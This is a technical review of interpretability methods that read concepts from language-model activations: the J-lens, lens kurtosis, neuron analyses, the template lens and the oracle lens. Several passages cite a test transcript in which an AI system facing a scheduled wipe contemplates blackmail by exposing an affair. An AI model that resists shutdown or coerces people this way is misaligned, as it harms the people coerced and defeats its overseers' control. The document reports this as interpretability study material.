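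Evidence from the output matrix is also mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering worked better when the vector, projected through the output matrix, favoured the target token more strongly (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts in five models).

But this correlation doesn't prove that the part along the token direction causes the model's behaviour. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over two or three example requests for each of fifteen software tools. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to a model's activations often switched its call from one tool to the other. When they removed the parts of this difference along all fifteen tool names' output-matrix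 directions in the middle layers of three models, 92 to 100 per cent of the switches still happened. At the last layer, the same removal left at most 2 switches among 210 pairs of tools. The output matrix is a poor guide to the middle layers, so what remained of the difference there may have included a J-lens part that caused the switches. Removing that part instead would show whether the choice of tool depends on token directions.

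## Which learned features and neurons line up with tokens

Whole activations and concept vectors are mixtures of many ingredients, so a small token share could mean that every ingredient lies slightly along token directions, or that a few lie close to them and most don't. Researchers can find out by examining the ingredients one at a time. SAE features are learned estimates of these ingredients. Neurons are parts of the model itself, and each neuron adds multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a minority of SAE features line up closely with a few tokens. The evidence on neurons is more mixed and comes largely from open models.

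### Lens kurtosis

To test a single direction, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* projects it through the J-lens. *Lens kurtosis*, written κ, measures how strongly the resulting scores are concentrated on a few tokens. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_V$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left(\frac{s_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

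The fourth power gives a few extreme scores more weight than many moderate ones. Subtracting 3 sets κ to zero for a normal distribution.

Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens. In a peaked readout, one token scores 10 and the other nine score 0. In a flat one, five tokens score 4 and five score −2. Both sets of scores have a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. In the peaked readout, one score is 9 above the mean and nine are 1 below it, so the average fourth power of the deviations is 657. Dividing by 81, the square of the variance, gives 8.1, and subtracting 3 gives a κ of 5.1. In the flat readout, every score is 3 from the mean, so the average fourth power is 81 and κ is −2.

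Kurtosis is not the same as the share of variance. The difference is easy to calculate for the random vocabulary used earlier for the chance level, with 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions:

| Vector | Share along the chosen tokens | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly along one token direction | 100% | 155 |
| Equal parts of 25 token directions | 100% | 6.0 |
| One token direction plus a random remainder | 6.5% | 0.7 |
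| Equal parts of 16 token directions plus a random remainder | 6.5% | 0.03 |

Kurtosis depends mainly on one or a few strong matches and barely reflects a share that is spread over many tokens. It also misses any part of the vector that doesn't affect the lens's token scores. If a vector gains a perpendicular component three times its own length, in directions that barely affect those scores, the scores and κ stay almost the same, but the share falls to a tenth of its previous value.

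### The count in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues calculated κ for the decoder directions of a million SAE features at layer 50, halfway through the model. A feature's decoder direction is the vector the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. As a baseline, they used random directions with matched covariance, which vary more along some dimensions than others, as real vectors do. This makes them a stricter control than evenly spread random directions.

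Most features had low kurtosis (κ), but a long tail had high kurtosis, meaning that the lens links them strongly to a few tokens. One feature, with a κ of 20.9 (the 99.9th percentile), responds to numeric constraints and ranges. Its top tokens include *limits*, *Limit*, *lím* and *limit*, but it is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model isn't about to write "limit".

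Features for syntax and bookkeeping dominate the low end of the distribution. A feature for the loop variable in a for-loop that counts down has a κ of 0.3, as does one for markdown section headers in academic papers. A feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation has a κ of 0.5. The top lens tokens of all three are unrelated to what the features seem to track.

Some peaked features only help predict the next token. Such an *output feature*, which the paper also calls a motor feature, becomes active immediately before a particular token and promotes it. For example, a hypothetical feature that was active after "San" and promoted *Francisco* would have a high κ, because its scores would be concentrated on one token. But a reader would learn little from it beyond what the model's ordinary next-token prediction already shows.

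To remove these features from the count, Gurnee and colleagues looked at each feature's strongest activations. They classed a feature as an output feature if the actual next token was among its top ten lens tokens more than 10 per cent of the time. They then counted how many of the remaining features in each layer passed a kurtosis threshold. The proportion starts to rise at the beginning of the workspace layers and peaks at about 15 per cent of the dictionary.

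The rule for output features affects this number. A feature for the mathematical concept of a limit could meet the 10 per cent criterion, because text about limits often contains the word "limit" and the feature could be active just before it often enough. The rule would then remove a feature that belongs in the count. It would also keep a feature that always promotes a word two tokens ahead, although that feature too only helps predict upcoming text.

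The 15 per cent is also a proportion of all features in the dictionary, not of those active at a given position. At least in the second half of the workspace layers, the features that pass the threshold are active more strongly than average but less often, so they make up a smaller share of the features active at a typical position than of the dictionary. None of these figures can be converted into a share of variance, because a feature that passes the threshold may still have much of its length outside J-space.

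### Why a peaked readout is not enough

Gurnee and colleagues treat high kurtosis as necessary but not sufficient for a feature to belong to the workspace, mainly because output features can also have high kurtosis. The formula allows two other kinds of false positive.

Reversing a direction doesn't change its κ, so a direction that strongly suppresses *limit* has the same κ as the opposite direction, which promotes it. J-space allows only non-negative weights, so the suppressing direction may lie almost entirely outside it.

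Tokens that hardly ever occur in training can also produce a peak, because their rows in the output matrix can have extreme lengths. A direction that happens to point partly towards one of these rows gets an extreme score without representing anything. Some of the dense features described earlier mostly promote such tokens, so interpreting a high κ requires checking which tokens produce it.

Whether high kurtosis is "necessary" also depends on the threshold. In the random vocabulary, a vector made of 25 token directions lies entirely in J-space but has a κ of 6, less than a third of the *limit* feature's, so a high threshold would exclude it. Kurtosis works best for finding features that correspond to one word and its variants, and a concept that the model represents through a large family of words is easier to miss.

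### How errors in the dictionary affect the count

Faults in the SAE also affect the count. Gurnee and colleagues warn that one feature may combine content inside J-space with content outside it. Suppose half the variance in a feature's scores comes from a part with a κ of 20.9 and the other half from an independent part with normally distributed scores. The combined κ is a quarter as large, about 5.2, and the feature may miss the threshold. If the added part barely affects the lens scores, κ stays high, and the whole feature counts as token-aligned even if most of its length isn't.

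*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems with learned dictionaries. An SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activation, called the error term, and a count of features omits whatever is in it. SAEs are also subject to *splitting*, where one concept becomes several narrower features, and *absorption*, where a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover.

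Feature splitting could change the 15 per cent figure considerably. If the dictionary at the peak layer also has a million entries, 15 per cent is 150,000 features, more than the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, so many features would have to share a main token. If a larger SAE divided *limit* into ten narrower features but left the loop variable as one, the proportion of token-aligned features would rise without any change in the model. Measuring the proportion with SAEs of several sizes would show how much splitting affects it.

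Neurons avoid these faults because they don't require a learned dictionary. Arora and colleagues tested neurons on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to choose between forms such as "is" and "are". When they kept about 200 feed-forward neurons and replaced the activations of the others with averages, the model's preference for the correct verb form remained almost intact. Neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE features.

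### Which directions neurons match

A feed-forward neuron has input weights, which determine how strongly it responds to an activation, and an output vector, which it multiplies by its response and adds to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues compared both with SAE features, which they divided by kurtosis (κ) into six groups of 2,000. They then found the feature whose direction best matched each neuron's weights. If the best match were equally likely to come from any group, each group would contain the best match for about 17 per cent of neurons.

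In the early workspace layers, up to 42 per cent of neurons had input weights whose best match was in the group with the highest κ, compared with 6 per cent for the group with the lowest. Output vectors show the same ordering, but most strongly in the late workspace layers. So neurons seem to start reading token-aligned content early in the band and to write it most often near the end.

The same pattern appears in individual neurons, without SAE features. The researchers compared each neuron with J-lens directions and an equal number of weight vectors from neurons in adjacent layers. A J-lens direction was the best match for about 15 per cent of neurons before the workspace layers and 60 to 65 per cent within them, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

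The direction that best matches a vector may still match it poorly. In 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 12,000 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.06 with a given vector and accounts for less than half a per cent of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that counted only overlaps stronger than 99.9 per cent of those with random directions. J-lens directions had much more strong overlap with neuron weights than expected by chance, while the directions of neighbouring neurons had only the chance amount. The preference is therefore real, but these analyses don't measure how much of a neuron's vector lies along token directions.

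### ROTATE

A neuron without a peaked readout may still contain parts that have one. If a vector is the sum of $n$ equally strong parts whose token scores are independent, its κ is the parts' average κ divided by $n$. For example, five parts with a κ of 20 each give a sum with a κ of 4. As $n$ grows, the combined scores approach a normal distribution.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use this idea in ROTATE, a method that looks for peaked directions near a neuron's weight vector. They calculate kurtosis with the output matrix, as in the logit lens, rather than with the J-lens. They started with neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B. In another OLMo model, kurtosis rose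 sharply early in training, so the model learns this property.

ROTATE needs only the weights and never runs the model. For a weight vector $w$, it proceeds as follows:

1. Reflect $w$ in a mirror through the origin, which gives a vector $v$ of the same length.
2. Adjust the mirror by gradient descent until $v$ has peaked token scores but still points roughly the same way as $w$.
3. Keep $v$ as a *vocabulary channel*, and mask the tokens with the most extreme scores so that the next round can't find the same channel.
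4. Start again from $w$, until there are 50 channels.

Step 2 minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\log\left(1+\text{Kurt}(vU)\right) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $vU$ is the list of token scores and $\lambda$ sets how much peakedness counts against closeness to $w$. A reflection can turn $w$ into any vector of equal length, so only the cosine term keeps the channels near the neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues also mask known faulty tokens from the start, because the search would otherwise tend to settle on them.

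A weight vector rebuilt from 50 channels has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original and more than 0.7 times its length. At exactly those two values, the squared error is 16 per cent of the original's squared length, so the reconstruction accounts for the other 84 per cent.

ROTATE designs its 50 directions for one particular weight vector and rewards each of them for staying close to it, so its good reconstruction is partly a result of the method. J-space uses fixed directions, so the direction for *limit* at a given layer is the same whatever vector is being rebuilt. This difference helps explain why J-space accounts for only small shares of concept vectors and activations.

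The reconstruction figure is weak evidence by itself. For example, 50 vectors of length 1 might each have a cosine of 0.7 with $w$, with the rest of each vector pointing in a random perpendicular direction. The random parts mean nothing, but they mostly cancel in the average, which has a length of 0.71 and a cosine of 0.99 with $w$. A channel can also have a peaked readout while lying mostly outside every small token cone, because kurtosis does not measure what share of the channel lies inside a cone.

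The better evidence for ROTATE comes from tests of which texts activate the neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and two in Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel, then wrote texts that matched the description and neutral texts that didn't. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the neutral ones. Depending on the layer, 46 to 71 per cent of the channels passed, compared with 33 to 49 per cent for SAE features matched to the same neurons and 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline.

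In Gemma 2, a method much closer to ordinary token reading did no better than chance. It repeatedly took the highest-scoring tokens from the neuron's own readout and masked them before taking the next group. The words at the top of a neuron's token list were therefore a poor guide to its activity, even where ROTATE could find meaningful directions nearby. These tests concern when a neuron is active, and a list of promoted tokens may describe the neuron's output better than what activates it.

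### What neurons write

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Much of the case against interpreting neurons is based on a different fact, that one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs.

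A neuron's inputs and outputs can give different impressions of what it does. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judging by these inputs, it seems to mix computer security with the Bible. But in both cases it adds the direction for *John*, which is missing from an automated description of its inputs.

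In gated feed-forward layers such as Llama's, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate value, which is close to zero unless the gate is open, and a second number, which can be positive or negative. When this neuron's gate is open, its activation is negative, so it subtracts its output vector $w$. The token *John* is therefore in the readout of $-w$, and someone who looked up only the tokens that $w$ promotes would miss it.

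ROTATE finds up to 50 channels in a weight vector, which can be consistent with a figure of 1 per cent. Many of those channels may concern related words, and ROTATE can also find tokens that the vector suppresses. Half of its analysis covers input weights, where unrelated triggers are common. Shone and Dunlap count only what a neuron writes on one occasion, with one sign. They show that this output is usually about one thing, which can be true even if most of the vector's length doesn't lie along token directions.

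They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The meaning of an individual output therefore seems to change less between layers than the tuned lens's corrections might imply.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for practical use based on their J-lens readouts and the passages and descriptions associated with their activity. Adding these neurons' output vectors to activations steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search. Because the selection also used passages and descriptions, the results don't show how well neurons chosen by J-lens readouts alone would work.

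Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar view of neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), though they did not test for tokens. They grouped the roles of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by the circuits the neurons take part in. Most neurons had only one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Using short descriptions in ordinary language, passages that activate a neuron could be told apart from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. A sentence can describe a role such as tracking a loop variable even when no single token names it, so a neuron can be easy to describe and still have a flat readout.

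## Words that take several tokens

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it has none for a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces. On a transcript about blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues found *black* and *ext* at the top of the lens's list. A reader has to guess that *black* is the start of *blackmail* and that *ext* is probably the start of *extortion*. On a question whose unspoken intermediate step was photosynthesis, the closest entry was *phot*. Phrases are also split. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and nothing in the list shows that they belong together.

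Whether a word gets its own token depends partly on its spelling. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens, but "hawaii" into four. The lack of a token direction for a word is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know the concept.

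### Why a whole word has no simple gradient

A J-lens direction shows how a small change to an activation affects a token's score. This is easy to compute because the model scores every token in the vocabulary at once. The probability of a two-token word, however, is a product:

$$P(\textit{blackmail}) = P(\textit{black}) \times P(\textit{mail} \mid \textit{black})$$

The model computes the second factor only after *black* is in the text, and most prompts don't continue with *black*. To get the gradient for the whole word, researchers would have to add *black* to the prompt, run the model again, and do the same for every other word. For 12,700 words at every position of the lens's 1,000 prompts, that would take 1.6 billion extra continuations. They could sample fewer positions, but each word would still need its own runs.

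Simple ways of reading a multi-token word from its individual tokens don't work well. From the direction for *black* alone, we can't tell blackmail from a black hole. Gurnee and colleagues tried averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens, which did not help. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that a sum or average of token vectors would be the same for "black hole" and "hole black".

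### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues therefore start from texts in which the word is about to appear. Their *template lens* gives each word a vector, called its template, in five steps:

1. Make a list of about 12,700 common words.
2. For each word $w$, have Claude write short passages that end just before $w$ would naturally come. The passages vary in topic, framing and register, and never contain $w$ itself.
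3. Run the model on these passages and average its activations at the last position. This gives a mean activation $\mu_w$ at each layer.
4. Subtract $\mu$, the mean over the passages for all words, to remove what the passages have in common.
5. Whiten the result by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that directions along which activations vary a lot anyway count for less.

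In one formula, the template at a given layer is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

The small term $\lambda I$ adds the same amount of variance to every direction. Without it, directions in which the passages hardly differ would get very large weights.

The word $w$ can have any number of tokens, because each passage stops before $w$ and the model never processes them. Researchers can use the template like a token direction. They read it by taking its inner product with an activation, and they can exchange two templates in a coordinate swap.

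The argument that a template approximates a J-lens direction again relies on Stein's lemma. If activations were normally distributed and the probability of $w$ depended only on the current activation, the template would point along the average gradient of that probability, apart from the effect of $\lambda$. Neither condition holds in a real model. The two lenses also differ because the J-lens includes effects on later positions, while a template covers only the next word.

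A small replication suggests that the approximation is loose. In *Template lens* (2026), the pseudonymous user ec75hash built templates for 12 words in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. For the single-token words, the median cosine between the template and the J-lens direction was 0.115. This is about eight times the typical cosine between random vectors of the same width, but one vector still accounts for only 1.3 per cent of the other's squared length. The replication estimated a covariance matrix in 5,120 dimensions from 624 passages, so $\lambda$ alone determined the weights in most directions. Using more passages might bring the templates closer to the J-lens directions.

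### Reading and swapping longer words

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on 126 questions, each with an unspoken intermediate concept of one to four tokens. They counted a concept as found if it was in a lens's top ten entries. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success fell sharply as concepts took more tokens. The template lens did about equally well at every length.

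They found the same pattern when they swapped one intermediate concept for another in 112 pairs, 59 of which involved longer words. One question identified a composer only by two ballets, *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and asked for his nationality. The model answered "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens directions for *tch* and *beeth*, the first tokens of the two names, produced neither change.

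Neither lens was clearly better on single-token concepts. The template lens was slightly worse at reading and somewhat better at swapping in these tests, but the results were reversed on another set of 50 such concepts. The template lens's advantage therefore seems to come from handling longer words, not from templates being better directions in general.

*Template lens* found a similar trend at a late layer of Qwen3.6-27B, using twelve new passages per word:

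| Tokens in the word | Words tested | J-lens success | Template lens success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% | 92% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 92% |

Only the trends are comparable, because the template lens had to rank the right word first among 12, whereas the J-lens had to place the word's first token in the top ten of 248,320. The last two rows also contain only two words each. When ec75hash extended the list to 175 words, many of them near-synonyms related to deception, the template lens ranked the right word first only 31 per cent of the time.

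Gong and colleagues ran a much larger test on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each of their 2,400 prompts describes a concept without using its name, which is two to four tokens long, and the correct answer is something related to that concept. For example, one prompt is about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to identify the object as a black hole before it can answer "event horizon".

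When a concept was on the template lens's list, it ranked in the top ten for 77 to 91 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. The measure is generous because it takes the best rank at any workspace layer, but the result supports Anthropic's finding that templates can reveal longer words.

The swaps worked much less well. Gong and colleagues counted a swap as clean if the new answer entered the model's top ten and the old one left it. Swaps with templates were clean in only 1.4 to 9.8 per cent of trials. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new answer entered the top ten in 28 per cent of trials, but the old one stayed there in 81 per cent.

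Differences in method may explain some, but probably not all, of the gap with Anthropic's results. Under the same protocol, vectors that Gong and colleagues derived differently gave clean swaps in 16 to 59 per cent of trials. A template is built to tell contexts apart, and the direction that does this best is not necessarily the one along which the model writes the concept.

The small replication had mixed results too. It used a simpler intervention, adding the difference between two words' mean activations. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer from "Russia" to "Germany", but the reverse swap did not change the answer. A control with unrelated words also disturbed the model's text. So far, only Anthropic has reported evidence that templates work well in swaps.

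### Where the template lens goes wrong

The template lens shares a fault with the tuned lens. It selects passages by the word that comes next, so a template can pick up anything that predicts that word, whether or not the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues found that its readings sometimes skip to the answer in early layers and miss the intermediate concept. The tuned lens does this more clearly. On a question that leads through *Mars* to *red*, it lists *red* from layer 38 onwards, where the J-lens still shows the earlier steps.

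The template lens is not especially good at predicting the next word. On transcripts where the model's next word was on the list, that word was among the top ten templates at the final layer only 67 per cent of the time. The J-lens predicted the next token more reliably. Applying the final normalisation first improved the template lens, but it was still less reliable than the J-lens.

A few words also kept appearing near the top in transcripts they had nothing to do with. Gurnee and colleagues removed these words from the list. This works in practice, but they concede that it isn't a principled solution, and it would hide such a word when it is relevant.

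Some templates fail because the passages don't lead the model to the intended word. In the 175-word set, ec75hash found 13 weak templates, including those for *infiltrate* and *scheming*. At the end of their passages, the model rarely ranked the word among its 50 most likely continuations. Keeping only the passages that worked lowered accuracy, because too few were left.

The most basic limitation is that someone has to choose the words in advance. Gong and colleagues found that a list of 12,800 entries, about the size of Anthropic's, contained only 10.8 per cent of the concepts in their prompts. Tripling the list raised this to 25.7 per cent. They took their entries from a lexical database and required exact matches. More than a third of their prompts concern people, places or organisations, so a list with more names might do better, but it would also take more computing time and money.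 They estimate that their list required 20 to 30 hours on an A100 chip, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for writing the passages.

The *Concept Lens* method uses the model to complete high-ranking J-lens tokens, such as *black*, into candidate concepts, with the prompt as context. It then compares a vector for each candidate with the activation. On average, this placed the right concept in the top ten for 36.6 per cent of prompts, compared with 21.7 per cent for the template lens.

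Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9 per cent of cases, so a fragment is often a good clue. But much of the information comes from the prompt, since the models still produced the right concept for 43 to 71 per cent of prompts without any clue from a lens. In Qwen3.6-27B, using the prompt alone worked better than adding first tokens from a variant of the J-lens. A plausible completion of *black* is therefore not evidence that the activation represents the whole word unless the completion is also compared with the activation.

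Larger template sets are now public. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* (2026) has templates for 13,174 words and phrases in Qwen3.6-27B, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand". The upload includes no test results, but researchers could use it to check how much of the missing variance multi-token words and phrases account for.

### Whether models assemble whole words

A lens for whole words is useful only if models represent whole words, and the early evidence that they do comes from words a model has just read. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to recover the current and preceding tokens from an activation. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of multi-token words and of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues interpret this loss of token information as a sign that the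 model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole.

This evidence is indirect because it shows that the pieces become harder to read, but not what replaces them. Feucht and colleagues also used the effect to extract units from 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama 2, about 45 per cent of the roughly 1,800 sequences they found were multi-token words or names, but the sequences included less than 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5 per cent were multi-token words or names. Many others were longer expressions or pieces of code, perhaps because Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large and splits fewer words.

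A more direct test is whether the model can recover the word from a single activation. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the activation at a word's last token in Llama 2 7B and inserted it into a new prompt for repeating the word. With activations from the best early layers, the model produced all of the word's tokens 64 per cent of the time. This worked with at least one layer for 77.4 per cent of words. It failed at every layer for the rest, so the model may not have a single representation for every word.

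Kaplan and colleagues also traced how the representation forms. In the first two or three layers, attention brings information from the word's earlier pieces to the last one. Feed-forward layers then add a vector for the whole word. To test this, they split single-token words such as "eating" into two pieces and removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5 per cent of the layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing random outputs had little effect.

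The model also uses the assembled word. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names into several tokens, Llama 2 still gave the right capital 88 per cent of the time. Removing the outputs that matched the country's name reduced this to 41 per cent, while removing random outputs reduced it to 74 per cent.

They also gave words of several tokens their own rows in the model's input and output matrices. They computed the new rows from the words' activations and trained a small correction, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model predicted the new tokens correctly 40.2 per cent of the time, about as often as the original model predicted the first piece of the same words (41.3 per cent). On English Wikipedia, the figures were 17.1 and 32.2 per cent. A word of several tokens can therefore have a usable output direction of its own, though the method worked less well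 on the English text than on the Arabic.

These experiments don't show whether the assembled word lies along a J-lens direction. Gong and colleagues tested this with 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They split each word in two, for example *air* and *port*, and asked the model to remember it. The prompt continued with an unrelated sentence about the capital of France, and they built a vector for the word from the activations in that sentence. They compared this vector with the J-lens directions for all 500 words, and the closest direction was the original word's in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases. Using only the first piece identified the original word in at most 58.2 per cent of cases, and averaging the two pieces did so in at most 66.8 per cent.

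The models therefore carry forward something much more specific than the pieces. But the test works only for words that have their own token, because other words have no J-lens direction to compare with, so it can't show that "photosynthesis" has a similar direction of its own. Gong and colleagues also weighted the positions in the sentence to make vectors for 300 other words match their J-lens directions as closely as possible, which makes agreement more likely.

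A vector can also be closer to the right direction than to 499 others without overlapping much with it. If the others are random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 with the right one would almost always be the highest, although that direction would account for only 1 per cent of the vector's squared length.

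## Reading phrases from an activation

It is impossible to build a template lens for every phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ four-token sequences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore describes a second extension of the J-lens, the *oracle lens*, in which a trained model generates candidate phrases. Gurnee and colleagues built one for Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model smaller than Sonnet 4.5.

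### How the oracle lens works

The method needs two fine-tuned models. The *oracle* takes an activation and writes a few short phrases. The *reconstructor* takes a phrase and returns a direction in the residual stream. Training runs in this order:

1. The researchers take phrases from the assistant's outputs and use the template lens to get a direction for each.
2. The reconstructor learns to predict these directions from the text of the phrases, so that it can also supply directions for phrases without a template. The researchers then freeze it.
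3. The oracle learns by reinforcement learning. It proposes a set of phrases for an activation, and its reward is higher the more of the activation's variance a non-negative sum of their directions reproduces.

To read an activation $h$, the researchers sample phrases $p_1, \dots, p_K$ from the oracle, get a direction $r(p_j)$ for each from the reconstructor, and find the weights that solve

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_K \ge 0}\;\Big\|\,h-\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_j\,r(p_j)\Big\|^2$$

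This is the same kind of decomposition as the one into J-lens tokens, but it uses phrases instead of tokens. The reward depends on the whole set of phrases, so a phrase whose direction duplicates another's doesn't increase the reward.

In the published examples, Gurnee and colleagues set $K$ to 10 and the phrase length to four tokens, and read the activations at layer 67. Across assistant turns in held-out transcripts, the trained oracle explained 31 per cent of the whitened variance on average.

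### What a phrase adds to a list of tokens

One example is a Python function that wrongly deletes entries from a dictionary while looping over it. At the indentation before the function's return statement, the oracle lens lists *delete keys while iterating*. The word "while" is needed to describe the bug, because the separate words *delete*, *keys* and *iterating* would also fit a correct function that first collects the keys in a loop and deletes them afterwards.

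Another prompt mentions a dangerous dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol). At the first word of the user's next message, before the assistant has replied, the readout includes *this dosage be toxic*. The phrase connects toxicity to this dose, whereas separate entries for *dosage* and *toxic* could mean only that the conversation is about overdoses in general. On the blackmail transcript, the J-lens shows only the fragment *black*, while the oracle lens gives *blackmail him by revealing* and *expose his affair and*.

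The details are less reliable. For the dictionary bug, the oracle lens also lists *TypeError: dictionary changed*, which Gurnee and colleagues count as the error the code would produce. The phrase describes the problem correctly, but Python raises a RuntimeError here, not a TypeError.

It is also uncertain how much of the relation comes from the activation. The reconstructor turns a whole phrase into one direction, and phrases with similar words may get similar directions regardless of word order. A fair test would compare how well *delete keys while iterating* and *delete keys after iterating* fit the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their evidence is the reconstruction figure and nine example prompts, and for two of those prompts they show the best-fitting of five readouts.

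Gong and colleagues provide a contrast of this kind for the Concept Lens, the method that completes J-lens fragments into candidate phrases. They gave a model two nearly identical logic puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. The model answered both with "Noor is the youngest", but the lens showed *contradiction between the statements* for the contradictory puzzle and *youngest person* for the consistent one.

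The kind of phrase the oracle lens produces also depends on position. At most tokens, the phrases look like the text that comes next. At full stops, line breaks and the ends of message blocks, they often comment on the situation instead. In the blackmail transcript, at the timestamp of an email that announces the AI system's scheduled wipe, one phrase is *This would be equivalent to my own deletion*. When the researchers sampled continuations from Haiku at this position, they got only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago", so the comment isn't a prediction of the next few words. The reward is the same at all positions, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the activations themselves probably differ. However, the phrases used in training came from the assistant's outputs, which may encourage comments in the assistant's voice.

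### Why 31 per cent and 10 per cent don't compare

It is tempting to set the 31 per cent for phrases against the figure of at most 10 per cent for tokens and conclude that phrases recover three times as much. Summaries make this easy to do. For example, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest on LessWrong, gives the token figure simply as "under 10% of activation variance". But almost everything about the two measurements differs:

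| | Tokens | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Coordinates | Ordinary | Whitened |
| Dictionary | One J-lens direction per vocabulary token | A template-like direction for any phrase |
| Directions per activation | About 25 | 10 in the published examples |
| Random control | Subtracted | None reported |

Whitening raised a share from 4 to 100 per cent in the earlier example, but it can also lower a share. Suppose activations have ten independent directions, one with variance 9 and nine with variance 1 each. A method that reproduces only the first direction explains 50 per cent of the ordinary variance but 10 per cent of the whitened variance.

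The missing control matters more for phrases than for tokens because there are far more possible phrases. By the chance formula used earlier, the best 10 of 100,000 random directions explain 3.8 per cent of a random vector in 4,096 dimensions. Allowing 1,000 options for each of four tokens gives a trillion phrases, and the best 10 of a trillion random directions explain 11.4 per cent. The oracle doesn't search through all possible phrases, so its chance level is probably lower. Haiku's width isn't public, so it may also differ from the 4,096 dimensions assumed here.

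Two uploads for Qwen3.6-27B by the user agu18dec show how much the variance explained depends on training. Versions of *Oracle Lens* trained only on example phrases, without reinforcement learning, explained 15 to 19 per cent of the whitened variance with eight phrases, compared with a ceiling of 48 per cent for the examples. Increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to 200,000 raised one version's share only from 15.7 to 17.9 per cent. In *Oracle Lens (AO)*, reinforcement learning against a frozen reconstructor raised the share from 12.0 to 15.5 per cent, with at most four directions per activation. Neither upload reports what single tokens explain under the same conditions, so neither shows how much phrases add.

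### Natural language autoencoders

Two months before the J-lens paper, Anthropic researchers published a less restricted method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe an activation in several short paragraphs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), the compressed form is text.

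The *verbaliser* is a copy of the model under study. The researchers insert the activation into its prompt in place of one token's input vector, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* is a copy of the same model's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads only the description, and a learned linear map turns its last vector into an estimate $\hat h$ of the activation. The share of variance explained is

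$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would therefore score 0. The researchers scale all activations to length 1, so the description doesn't have to convey their size.

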